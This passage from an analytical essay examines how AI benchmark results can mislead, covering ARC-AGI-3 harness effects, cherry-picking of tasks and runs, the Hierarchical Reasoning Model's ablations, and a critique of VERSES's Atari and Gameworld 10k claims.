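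If the reference human needed *h* moves to finish a level and the agent needed *a*, the agent scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, capped slightly above 1. An agent that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a game with six levels, an agent that matches the human on the first three and finishes no others scores 6/21, or 29%. The final score is the average over all games.

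The foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, each seeing a game only once, and kept a game only if at least two people finished it. It describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but this means only that some people finished each game. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 145 of 342 attempts at the public games succeeded (42%). All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only two of 14 solved another. Scores are measured against the median player among those who completed each level, so a score of 100% is well above what an average person would get. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester scored 48%.

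When the test came out in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Better models account for much of this rise, but the harness accounts for a good deal too. The foundation had chosen a simple harness, with the same instructions for every model and no tools, so that nobody could gain an advantage by building special software around a model. In July, OpenAI's researchers investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. When the researchers kept the reasoning and had the model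 summarise long histories, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, accepted part of this argument. As The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize now runs some models in two ways. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while a "provider adapter" preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results for that model, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the standard scores of the three later ones:

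| Model | Standard harness | Highest score ARC Prize lists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

The two columns rank the models differently. Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness and slightly behind it in the other column. This matters for new architectures because a harness can treat every system identically and still suit some much better than others. A state space model keeps its memory in an internal summary, and a harness that restarted the model before every move would erase that memory, so its developers could fairly object to the score.

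The foundation's reason for distrusting special harnesses is also sound. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the others. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, announced a harness that has a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. The team used only the public games, reran those with low scores using a stronger model, and kept the better result. The best verified score on the private games at the time was 7.78%. A 99% score on games that anyone can study is weak evidence for the method, though the method may well be good. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public games by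 replaying recorded human moves.

The competition version of the test restricts hardware and blocks internet access. Faisal reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using an open language model on a single graphics card. The agent tests guesses about each game in short bursts of moves and saves the confirmed rules in files it can consult later. Frieder attributes the score to a combination of many design, training and inference choices, none decisive by itself.

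ARC-AGI-3 also allows an early comparison for a less common design, the diffusion language model. The company Inception entered its diffusion model Mercury 3 Preview in October. The model scored 0.17%, compared with 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The two scored within a point of each other on both earlier ARC tests, which are not interactive. One model and two very low scores are weak evidence about diffusion models in general.

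### Limits of games as tests

Developers have studied the Atari games for more than a decade, and there are many guides to them online. A language model's training data probably includes instructions for getting through Montezuma's Revenge. Private games reduce this problem but don't remove it. The foundation's paper describes how Gemini 3, working on one of the earlier ARC tests, correctly matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta without being given the colour code, evidently because its training data included a lot of ARC material. The paper suggests that developers can, intentionally or not, cover a whole type of puzzle by generating huge numbers of similar ones. A private test set of the same type is then no longer very new to the model. AI GameStore has a related weakness because its private games are adaptations of very popular ones. Human raters found the mechanics of the copies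 close to those of the originals, and a model's training data may include reviews and videos of the originals.

Game scores may also be a poor guide to performance on other work. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, but it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness partly explains the low score, but even with OpenAI's settings the model was below the estimated human average on the public games. A prediction of its mathematical ability based on that score would have been far too low. A high game score could just as easily lead to a prediction that is too high, because a game has clear rules, quick feedback and an easy restart after every failure, and a lot of useful work has none of these.

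The hardest problem in comparing architectures is prior knowledge. Bellemare and colleagues warned that people bring knowledge to a game that is difficult to build into an agent. A person who sees a ladder expects to climb it, and a language model has read about ladders, but an agent that starts from nothing has to learn what a ladder does by trying it. Atari 100k counts only the steps an agent plays, so a model pretrained on many lifetimes' worth of reading can still satisfy the rules.

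ARC-AGI-3 leaves out language and cultural symbols to reduce the gap, but its scoring puts agents that learn from scratch at a disadvantage. In the foundation's official runs, a level ends once the agent has used five times as many moves as the reference human. If people need 50 moves, the agent gets 250, a tiny fraction of what Atari 100k allows. Thinking between moves does not count toward this limit. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC tests, reports that an agent of this kind did best in a preview held before the full test came out. The agent, StochasticGoose, is a small image-processing network trained by reinforcement learning, and it scored 12.58%. The preview had different games, so this score is not comparable with later ones.

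The difference in prior knowledge matters most when a developer claims that an architecture learns faster. Comparing a pretrained model with an untrained one is a poor test of that claim, so the useful baseline is another system that starts with the same knowledge. Developers who enter a common test could at least report what their system learned beforehand and how much computation it used during play.

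### How rarely developers test broadly

Even when many shared tests exist, most developers use very few of them. The best count comes from robotics, where vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", into movements for a robot arm. Researchers test these models in simulated kitchens and workshops. In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to go through 1,704 papers that cited at least one of 17 benchmarks, and a person checked every entry. They found 657 results for more than 509 models. 81% of the models had results on only one benchmark, 6% had results on three or more, and three models had results on at least five.

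This doesn't prove that developers were hiding bad results. Some may have tested real robots or used benchmarks outside the 17. Running many benchmarks is also difficult in practice because each comes with its own simulator and software requirements. One needs Python 3.8 and another needs Python 3.10, so they can't run in the same installation. If every team connects its model to every benchmark separately, 6 models and 14 benchmarks require 84 connections.

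Choi and colleagues built a harness that reduces this to 20, one for each model and one for each benchmark. Each benchmark runs in a container, a sealed package with all the software it needs, and the model runs separately as a server. During a test, the benchmark sends the camera images and the instruction, the model sends back a movement, and the simulator carries it out and returns the next images. Connecting a new model typically takes about 50 lines of code. The harness also records the settings of every run. It can run many copies of a simulation at once, which cut the time for 2,000 trials on LIBERO, a common benchmark of household tasks, from about 14 hours to 18 minutes.

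The harness was checked by trying to reproduce published results for six models on three benchmarks, wherever a trained version was available. On LIBERO, all six came within about two percentage points of the published score. The gaps were larger on SimplerEnv, where two of the three models fell 6 and 8 points short. Overall, the reproduced scores were close to the published ones.

This was difficult, however, because small undocumented settings had large effects. A model called X-VLA succeeded in 97.8% of trials on LIBERO, but in only 42% when the harness read the robot's position from the wrong source. Treating a movement relative to the current position as an absolute position, or the reverse, gave a success rate of 0%. The two look alike because both are lists of seven numbers. One model also scored 0% without an input that existed only in its developers' private version of the simulator.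 Choi and colleagues found these errors only by comparing intermediate values with the original code.

An outsider who tests an unfamiliar architecture and gets a very low score should therefore check the connection between the model and the benchmark before blaming the model. Developers can make this check much easier by publishing a working example with known results. They also have to supply the models. Most vision-language-action models need additional training for each benchmark, so a team that wants results on ten benchmarks may have to train ten versions, and no harness removes the need for that training.

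The reproduced scores show how testing on a single benchmark can miss a large difference between models. On LIBERO, X-VLA scored 97.4% and another model, DB-CogACT, scored 94.7%. On the SimplerEnv tasks, with the same type of simulated robot for both, X-VLA scored 94.8% and DB-CogACT scored 63.5%.

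## How choosing tasks and runs can make a system look better than it is

Developers who report only a few tasks have to choose which ones, and the choice can make a weak system look like a winner. Suppose a company builds a game-playing agent that is worse than its main rival. On each of 26 games it has a 30% chance of getting the higher score, and the results on different games are independent. If the company names three games in advance, the chance that its agent wins all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If it plays all 26 first and then looks for three wins to show, the chance that it finds them is

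1 − 0.7²⁶ − (26 × 0.3 × 0.7²⁵) − (325 × 0.3² × 0.7²⁴) ≈ 99.3%

The subtracted terms are the probabilities of zero, one and two wins. The agent wins about eight games on average, and with eight wins the company can choose from 56 sets of three.

The announcement would look the same whether the company named the games in advance or picked them afterwards, but it would be much stronger evidence if the games were named in advance. A much better agent, with an 80% chance of winning each game, would win three games named in advance 51% of the time. Three such wins are therefore about 19 times as likely from the better agent as from the worse one. If the company picks the games afterwards, either agent will almost certainly have three wins to report, so a reader learns almost nothing from them.

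Results on different games are not independent, since an agent that is good at Pong will probably be good at other games with a ball and a paddle. This makes an agent more likely to win three games named in advance, and a search through all 26 less likely to find three wins. In the extreme case, where an agent wins either every game or none, both probabilities are 30%. A varied suite tests general ability better, but it also gives a developer who reports selectively more results to choose from.

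### The best of several runs

Training is also partly random, so a developer who trains the same agent ten times gets ten different scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 0.6 for the best of two and 2.5 for the best of 100. For an agent that averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten runs would average about 65. If an equally good rival has only one run, the best of ten will beat it ten times out of eleven, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the highest.

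Reporting the best run for both systems does not solve the problem. Say one agent averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 20, and another averages 60 with a standard deviation of 5. Their best runs of ten will be about 81 and 68, so the worse agent comes out ahead because its scores vary more.

Selecting runs can also undo much of the benefit of naming the tasks in advance. The weak agent wins a game 30% of the time when it and its rival are each run once. If their scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the agent's best run of ten beats a single run of the rival about 75% of the time. Its chance of winning all three named games then rises from 2.7% to about 43%.

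### How much the winner depends on the tasks

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, measured how much the choice of tasks affects rankings on several well-known suites. For SuperGLUE, which has eight language tasks, they used the scores of about 55 models to rank them again on every possible selection of tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three rankings.

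They found similar disagreement in Long Range Arena, which tests transformers modified to handle long inputs. The model with the best average score did not come first on any of the five tasks they ranked separately. Removing one task from the average changed the winner in two of the four cases they list.

Many of these models were closely related and had similar scores, so small differences were enough to change their order. The study shows that rankings are fragile, but it does not show that researchers had taken advantage of this. Dehghani and colleagues call that possibility "rigging the lottery". They argue that in fields without an agreed test, researchers tend to find experimental set-ups that fit their models, sometimes without realising it, and leave out the experiments that failed.

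Dehghani and colleagues were just as critical of the established tests. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, require a model to relate two or more pieces of text to each other. This favours transformers, which can compare the pieces directly through attention. Dehghani and colleagues also point out that researchers have tuned established models to the popular benchmarks for years, so a completely new approach starts at a disadvantage. They suggest that reviewers use a benchmark score as a basic check on a new idea rather than demand a record score. This seems right for an early architecture, provided that its developers don't claim it outperforms other models.

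Forecasting research gives a clearer estimate of how much the choice of datasets can improve a method's rank. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ran seven classical statistical methods and six neural networks on more than a dozen standard datasets, including retail sales, tourism and road traffic. For each method, they looked for the set of datasets that gave it the best possible rank. Published studies in this field typically use three to six datasets.

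If the three datasets were chosen to favour a particular method, 54% of the methods could be presented as the best and 92% as among the top three. With four datasets the figures were 46% and 77%, and with six, 77% could still be presented as among the top three. Informer, a transformer designed for long series, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, and its developers could have presented it as the best method on as many as five datasets. According to Roque and colleagues, the risk of wrongly naming a method the best was about 40% lower with six datasets than with three.

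These percentages are the most a researcher could achieve by running everything, seeing all the results, and then choosing. The study does not estimate how often anyone does this.

Results on many datasets can still mislead if researchers selected those datasets from a larger pool. In *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), the archive's maintainers demonstrated this with a deliberately bad method for classifying sequences of measurements, which deletes the first quarter of every sequence and compares the rest in the usual way. The method was clearly a bad idea across the whole archive, but it beat the standard method on all twenty datasets that the maintainers picked. They note that an outsider has practically no way to tell whether a researcher chose a subset before or after seeing the results.

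Even a random choice of tasks can mislead when there are few of them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared rankings of AI agents on random selections of tasks with their rankings on the full benchmarks. The rankings usually agreed fairly well, but in the worst case, on the science coding benchmark SciCode, the correlation was −0.19, so the order was slightly closer to reversed than to correct. Selecting tasks of medium difficulty was safer, and the lowest correlation was 0.56.

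### Evidence that published choices did little harm

If researchers often chose datasets that made their designs look good, those designs should do worse on other datasets. In *HARENA*, Burzer, King and colleagues (2026) tested this in human activity recognition, a field where small new architectures appear regularly. Models in this field use the motion sensors in a phone or watch to work out what its wearer is doing, such as walking or climbing stairs. The researchers trained 16 neural architectures from earlier papers in the same way on 29 datasets. For each architecture, they separated the datasets reported in its original paper from the rest.

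The reported datasets were easier on average, so instead of comparing raw scores, the researchers measured how far each architecture scored above or below the median architecture on the same dataset. Eight of the 16 architectures did better on their reported datasets and eight did worse. When the researchers cut the sensor recordings into two-second windows instead of three-second ones, six did better and ten did worse. The top eight architectures overall were also the top eight on the 14 datasets that none of the original papers had reported.

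This is good evidence that the designs themselves do not depend on the familiar datasets. But the study is observational, since Burzer and colleagues had to rely on the publication record to decide which datasets the designers had seen. If the designers used a dataset during development without reporting it, the architecture may have an advantage there too, which the comparison would hide. The opposite error is possible if designers dropped datasets on which an architecture did badly, because those would make its reported datasets look unusually favourable.

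The study also leaves open whether the margins in the original papers were fair. The researchers trained every architecture with the same settings, which removed any advantage it had gained from extra tuning, a weak baseline or a lucky run. Those are some of the main ways to inflate a published comparison, so the study could not measure how much they contributed to the original margins. It could also have missed a small effect, since six of the architectures had only two reported datasets in the collection and the researchers trained each configuration with a single random seed.

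The field's use of shared datasets may explain part of the result. Of the 16 architectures, 13 had published results on a dataset called Opportunity and 11 on one called PAMAP2. When almost everyone uses the same datasets, a researcher has little freedom to choose. The result may not hold in fields where developers pick their own tasks, and it is probably least relevant to purpose-built benchmarks.

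HARENA also confirms that the choice of datasets can greatly change how systems rank. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between two single datasets, the median τ was only 0.21, so about 40% of pairs switched order. Between two sets of 14 datasets, it was 0.68, so about one pair in six still switched. A random forest, a much older method that combines many decision trees, ranked well below the leaders overall but beat the top architecture on 11 of the 29 datasets, which is more datasets than most papers report.

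### VERSES: from 26 Atari games to three

VERSES, which develops active inference agents, is an example of how a broad test can shrink over time. In its 2024 roadmap, the company committed to Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with limited practice, and hoped to publish the results in the third or fourth quarter of that year. It expected to match leading systems at the full practice limit and then beat them "vastly" with a tenth of the practice.

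The company published results on three games, Pong, Boxing and Freeway, on 20 January 2025. VERSES's *Mastering Atari Games with Natural Intelligence* describes an agent that practised each game for only 10,000 steps, a tenth of the limit. For comparison, the company trained a transformer-based agent called IRIS on the same number of steps, once for two hours and once for two days. The post gives these scores from a sample of games, with the agent's points before the computer opponent's:

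| Game | VERSES's agent | IRIS, 2 hours of training | IRIS, 2 days of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20–6 | 0–20 | 6–20 |
| Boxing | 83–63 | 46–45 | 37–69 |
| Freeway (roads crossed) | 17 | 0 | 0 |

These are impressive results for roughly 12 minutes of play, and giving IRIS two days was generous. But they come from individual games, and the post's Pong chart shows each system's highest score. Published Atari 100k scores are normally averages over several runs, so they aren't comparable with a highest score. The standard human reference for Freeway is about 30 crossings, so 17 is a little over half the human level.

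VERSES chose IRIS because it was "the fastest for us to deploy". In the same post, it named EfficientZero and BBF as the top two systems on Atari 100k, but it used their published results from 100,000 steps instead of training them on 10,000. It still listed as a highlight that its agent had "matched or exceeded performance of top ranking models". A comparison with those two systems at 10,000 steps would matter more for that claim than the comparison with IRIS.

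A reader also cannot tell how many games the company tried. The highlights mention two games besides Pong, while the main text refers to "several other games" and then shows two. If the company tried only these three, it could not have picked them for their results, although it could still have started with games that suited its method. The three results would be much weaker evidence if it had tried ten.

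VERSES published a more informative technical post the same day, *Achieving Human-Level Atari Gameplay with Object-Centric Priors and Active Inference*. It charts the individual Pong runs and their interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. The researchers acknowledged that scores varied a lot with the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, but said that even their worst runs were competitive with IRIS.

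The technical post also says VERSES would leave games out of the 12-minute challenge if they give points very rarely or have a long story, because people can't master those in 12 minutes either. The reason is sensible and the company stated it openly, but the rule is loose enough to allow a lot of discretion. Freeway, for instance, gives no points until the chicken has crossed the whole road, and it is unclear whether that is rare enough to exclude it. Publishing a list of the excluded games before the first run would have removed the doubt.

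The company called all these results preliminary. It promised more games, outside validation and a full paper, and said it still intended to run the 100k test.

### AXIOM and Gameworld 10k

*AXIOM*, a paper the company's researchers released at the end of May 2025, describes an agent of the same name that uses no neural networks. The agent first represents the pixels on the screen as a small number of objects, each with a position, a colour and a size. It then sorts the objects into types and matches each one's movement to a pattern such as falling or bouncing. Finally, it learns which events change that movement or bring points by looking at each object and its nearest neighbour. It adds a new pattern when an observation fits none of the existing ones, and occasionally merges patterns that are nearly the same. It chooses its moves by simulating possible futures and favouring those with a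 high expected reward and those it should learn from.

The researchers did not test AXIOM on Atari games. They created Gameworld 10k, a suite of ten simple arcade games, and gave every agent 10,000 steps per game. A language model helped them write the games. One resembles Pong and another the phone game Flappy Bird. In a post that accompanied the paper, VERSES's *AXIOM*, the researchers list the rules that all ten games follow, and these match the agent's built-in assumptions closely:

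| Rule of the games | Assumption in the agent |
|---|---|
| Objects are shapes of a single colour | An object has one colour, one position and one size |
| Objects move in straight stretches | Movement consists of straight-line patterns |
| Objects affect each other only on contact or at close range, one interaction at a time | Only the nearest object matters |
| Points arrive in the same step as the event that earned them | The current situation is enough to predict the reward |

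In the post, the researchers themselves attribute the agent's success on Gameworld 10k "precisely" to the match between its assumptions and the way the games work. The suite is therefore a good test of whether correct assumptions speed up learning, but it is a poor test of how the agent would do in games designed without knowledge of those assumptions, which Atari would have provided.

In other respects the experiment was a clear improvement on January. The baselines were BBF, one of the two leading systems that the company had not run before, and DreamerV3, a widely used agent from Google DeepMind. The researchers kept most of the published settings for both. They ran every agent ten times on every game and reported the averages for all ten games:

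| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM had the highest average on six games, by a very large margin on Gold and Hunt. It tied for the highest on Aviate and Jump and came last on Cross and Drive. The researchers nevertheless wrote that its average was "higher, or on par" in every game, which is wrong for Cross and Drive. Judging by the spread between runs, AXIOM trailed DreamerV3 by about 3.5 standard errors on Cross and BBF by about 5 on Drive. Readers can check this only because the researchers published the whole table. If they had reported only three games of their choice, nobody outside would have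 known about the losses.

The researchers also built a version of AXIOM in which they tuned the distance at which objects interact for each game. It had a higher average score than the untuned version on nine of the ten games, but they reported it in a separate column and used the untuned version for the main comparison.

In the same table's ablations, removing the preference for informative moves raised AXIOM's average score on eight of the ten games, even though that preference is central to active inference, the theory behind the agent. Many of the differences were small compared with the spread between runs. The researchers explain that this curiosity led the agent into informative situations where it lost points. Removing the merging of similar patterns had a much larger, negative effect, and the score on Gold fell from 190 to 45. Over 10,000 steps, most of the advantage therefore seems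 to have come from the assumptions about objects and the merging, and little from curiosity.

### What the press release made of the paper

In the paper, the researchers write that they have not yet used AXIOM on the complicated tasks common in this field, and that they designed its assumptions by hand. They name Atari and Minecraft as goals for future work.

In the headline of its 2 June announcement, VERSES (2025) called the suite the "'Gameworld 10k' Atari Challenge", although the suite contains no Atari games. It also described the suite as "an advanced successor to the Atari 100K Challenge". It did not mention that it had built the suite itself, or the limitations that the researchers had listed, such as the hand-designed assumptions. Investors and journalists are more likely to read the announcement than the paper, and they would reasonably conclude that AXIOM had passed a harder version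 of Atari 100K, although it had not been tested on Atari 100K.

The announcement also compared AXIOM with only one of the two baselines. The figures for both are in a white paper for general readers, VERSES's *Mastering Gameworld 10k in Minutes with the AXIOM ‘Digital Brain’*:

| | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised score | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Steps to competent play | 3,175 | 16,638 | 24,207 |
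| Hours on a graphics processor | 0.16 | 0.58 | 6.23 |
| Parameters | 0.95 million | 6.5 million | 420 million |

BBF and DreamerV3 played about equally well, but DreamerV3 was far larger and slower. By choosing DreamerV3 for the comparison, the company could say that AXIOM was 39 times faster and 400 times smaller. Against BBF, AXIOM was 3.6 times faster and 7 times smaller. Those are still good results, and AXIOM saves time by needing fewer steps. According to the timings in *AXIOM*, each of its steps takes two to four times as long as one of BBF's because AXIOM plans ahead.

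The claim of "60% better gameplay" is based on normalised scores, for which VERSES itself set 0 as random play, 0.5 as competent play and 1 as the best possible play. The percentage depends heavily on where zero is set, so the 0.29 gap between the scores is safer to quote.

### The commissioned validation

The press release described the results as validated by a third party. VERSES had given the paper, the proofs and the code to Soothsayer Analytics, a data science consultancy. *Verses’ AXIOM* (Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal, 2025) reports ten reruns of AXIOM and DreamerV3 on each of the ten games, but none of BBF. The averages were within one standard deviation of the published ones. In the reruns, DreamerV3 was ahead on Cross, Drive and Impact, and AXIOM was far ahead on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt.

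The consultants' report supports the score claim because it makes invented numbers or a lucky set of runs very unlikely. But since the consultants used VERSES's own code and games, they could not tell whether AXIOM would do well on anything else. The report also lists Agrawal, one of its authors, as a research assistant at VERSES, while the press release places Agrawal at Soothsayer. This may be a slip, but readers need to know which is right when a company presents a report as independent.

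The consultants' figures also show how much the advantage in learning speed depends on the definition of success. They counted the steps each agent needed to reach two thresholds. The first was specific to each game, and AXIOM had an obvious advantage on some games. For example, only three of DreamerV3's ten runs on Gold reached the threshold, and only four on Hunt.

The second threshold was the same for all games and followed VERSES's own definition of basic competence. Deshpande and colleagues report that AXIOM took an average of 2,063 steps to reach it across the ten games. They give no average for DreamerV3, but the figures in their table average about 2,067 steps, counting only successful runs, so the two agents are practically equal on this measure. The threshold is low, since an agent can pass it while still losing points slightly faster than it gains them, but the result still shows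 that the press release's claim of "6 times more sample-efficient" is true only for some definitions of having learned a game.

### The case for simpler games

It was reasonable for VERSES to build its own suite. An Atari game tests many abilities at once, including interpreting a busy picture and connecting a reward with something the player did much earlier. An agent that quickly learns how objects move may still fail because it lacks one of these other abilities. The researchers kept the pictures simple and the rewards immediate so they could study fast learning separately.

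Atari games also have quirks that are irrelevant to this question. In its post about AXIOM, VERSES gives the example of Kaboom!, in which a player who misses bombs does not lose a life until much later. The ball in Pong disappears at intervals. Such details are difficult to change in the original games, whereas the Gameworld games are short Python programs that anyone can edit. The researchers edited them to change the colour or shape of every object halfway through a game. AXIOM coped well with new shapes, and after a change of colour its score dropped slightly and then recovered. Atari 100k has no equivalent test.

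They also checked whether the games were impossible for the other agents. With more than 10,000 steps, BBF and DreamerV3 improved on the games where they had seemed no better than random play. So the suite does measure a difference in learning speed, at least for games of this type.

Most importantly, the company released the code for both the games and the agent. Other researchers can add their own systems, look for settings that suit BBF better, or write an eleventh game that breaks one of the assumptions. The games have a permissive licence, and the agent's licence allows academic use. The benchmark is purpose-built, but rivals can run it and the company's own system lost two of the ten games, which makes it much better than a private demonstration.

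These are good reasons to add Gameworld 10k to the Atari test, but they don't explain why it should replace that test. VERSES also changed its view of Atari at a convenient time. In January, when it had good scores to show, it called Atari games "the gold standard" for judging whether an agent can handle complex, changing systems. By June, it was describing the classic game benchmarks as "poor surrogates" that reward tricks, although the games' quirks had been there all along. A poor result on the 26 Atari games, published next to the good one on Gameworld, would have shown which of AXIOM's assumptions fail outside its own suite, and the researchers have said that finding better assumptions is their next step.

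### What has followed

On 17 June 2025 VERSES added an update to its 2024 roadmap. The update, which begins "As promised", lists what the company considered its successes, including the three Atari games, Gameworld 10k and two contests in the code-breaking game Mastermind against language models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. The list contains no result for all 26 games. Mastermind is also an easy test, because the computer scientist Donald Knuth published a method in 1977 that always solves the standard version in five guesses or fewer. Comparing the system with a simple program of that kind would have been more informative than comparing it with a language model.

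VERSES has since used at least one test that others designed. As of May 2026, its page of main results, *Active Inference Research*, included robots tidying a simulated home in Habitat, a benchmark from Meta. The page also listed Gameworld 10k, but no full Atari 100k result. The list may be incomplete, so the company may still have run that test. The only rerun of AXIOM listed there is Soothsayer's, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated the experiment without a commission. VERSES has presented supporting results from three games for its 2024 prediction about learning Atari games with a tenth of the usual practice, and only one of the three has a good average over repeated runs.

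## Separating the effect of the architecture from the effect of its training

Even if a developer reports every task and averages over many runs, a higher score does not show that the architecture caused it. The best-documented recent example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released in June 2025. Outsiders confirmed that it did well for its size, but when they replaced its hierarchical component with an ordinary transformer, the score fell by only a few points.

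### Two modules and an outer loop

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, based the design on the brain, where some regions work more slowly than others. HRM has two modules of the same size, each a stack of four transformer layers with its own internal state. If *x* is the puzzle, *l* the state of the low-level module and *h* the state of the high-level module, the updates are

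*l* ← *F*(*l*, *h*, *x*) at every step

*h* ← *G*(*h*, *l*) at every second step

The low-level module is supposed to work out details until it settles on a partial result. The high-level module then uses that result to change the plan, which gives the low-level module a new problem. One pass through the model runs the low-level module four times and the high-level module twice, and the model reads its answer from *h*.

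An outer loop repeats this process up to 16 times, starting each pass from the final states of the previous one. Training corrects the model after every pass, a method called deep supervision. It also trains the model to predict whether its answer is right, so that it can stop early and move on to another puzzle. Each pass has six module runs of four layers each, so 16 passes amount to 384 layers of calculation from a model with only 27 million parameters.

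HRM's headline result came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each task has two or three pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but has harder rules, often several in combination. HRM scored 40.3% (usually quoted as 41%) on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 5% on those of ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

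Wang and colleagues also tested HRM on mazes and on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles they compiled. HRM solved 55% of the Sudoku puzzles after training on 1,000 examples, and nearly all of them after training on 3.8 million. Their abstract, however, describes "nearly perfect performance" on Sudoku with only 1,000 training examples.

The baseline for HRM was an eight-layer transformer of the same size, trained on the same data. It scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on the Sudoku puzzles and mazes. However, the transformer answered in a single pass, whereas HRM had both the two modules and the outer loop, so the comparison could not show which of them mattered.

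### What ARC Prize found

The ARC Prize Foundation keeps some tasks off the internet to check claims like this one. It calls them semi-private because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the company that runs it. The foundation says it began certifying scores after organisations became eager to announce them, for example at product launches.

Under ARC Prize's current rules, a team that wants verification must publish its full solution, which must run in under 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000. ARC Prize runs the solution once and accepts a new score if the public and semi-private results are within 10 percentage points of each other for ARC-AGI-1, or within 3 for ARC-AGI-2. It verifies few submissions. Commercial models don't have to be open, but their providers must take in more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many customers has less reason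 to build a model around one test. A start-up with a closed model and a new architecture would normally qualify under neither rule.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, from August 2025, reports that HRM, whose code was public, scored 32% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, at a cost of about $149, and 2% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Both scores are just close enough to the public ones to meet the current rules. The ARC-AGI-2 run took 12 hours 35 minutes, which is over the time limit, but ARC Prize had itself added about 50 minutes of optional steps and accepted the result. The drop on ARC-AGI-1 from 41% on the public tasks to 32% could partly be chance, because there were only 100 semi-private tasks. If the tasks were random draws of equal difficulty, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, and the semi-private tasks are somewhat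 harder. ARC Prize called 32% impressive for such a small model but did not consider 2% meaningful progress.

Its researchers then put a transformer with the same number of parameters in HRM's place and left everything else in the pipeline alone, including the outer loop. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, gives figures from this analysis that allow a comparison like the one for Tern, the hypothetical timetable solver:

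| | No outer loop | With the outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer of equal size | about the same as HRM | 35.7% |
| HRM | 19% | 39.0% |

The loop adds about 20 points to HRM's score, and using its two modules instead of a transformer adds about 3. Some of those 3 points may not come from the modules, because nobody had tuned the transformer for this pipeline, and HRM runs 24 layers on each pass while the transformer runs eight.

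One extra pass, or refinement, raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from training with the loop. Even when both models had to answer in one pass, a model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained without refinement.

The loop is part of HRM, and Wang and colleagues' paper describes it in detail. But almost any network can be run in such a loop, so the gain it brings is not evidence that HRM's two modules help. The Universal Transformer of 2018 already combined a loop with a learned stopping rule.

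The paper offers some evidence for the two-module idea. After training, the high-level module's activity varied along roughly three times as many dimensions as the low-level module's, and Wang and colleagues point to a similar ratio between regions of the mouse brain. They acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. It suggests that the modules learn to do different things, but the ablation suggests that this division of labour contributes little to the score.

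### Training on the demonstration pairs

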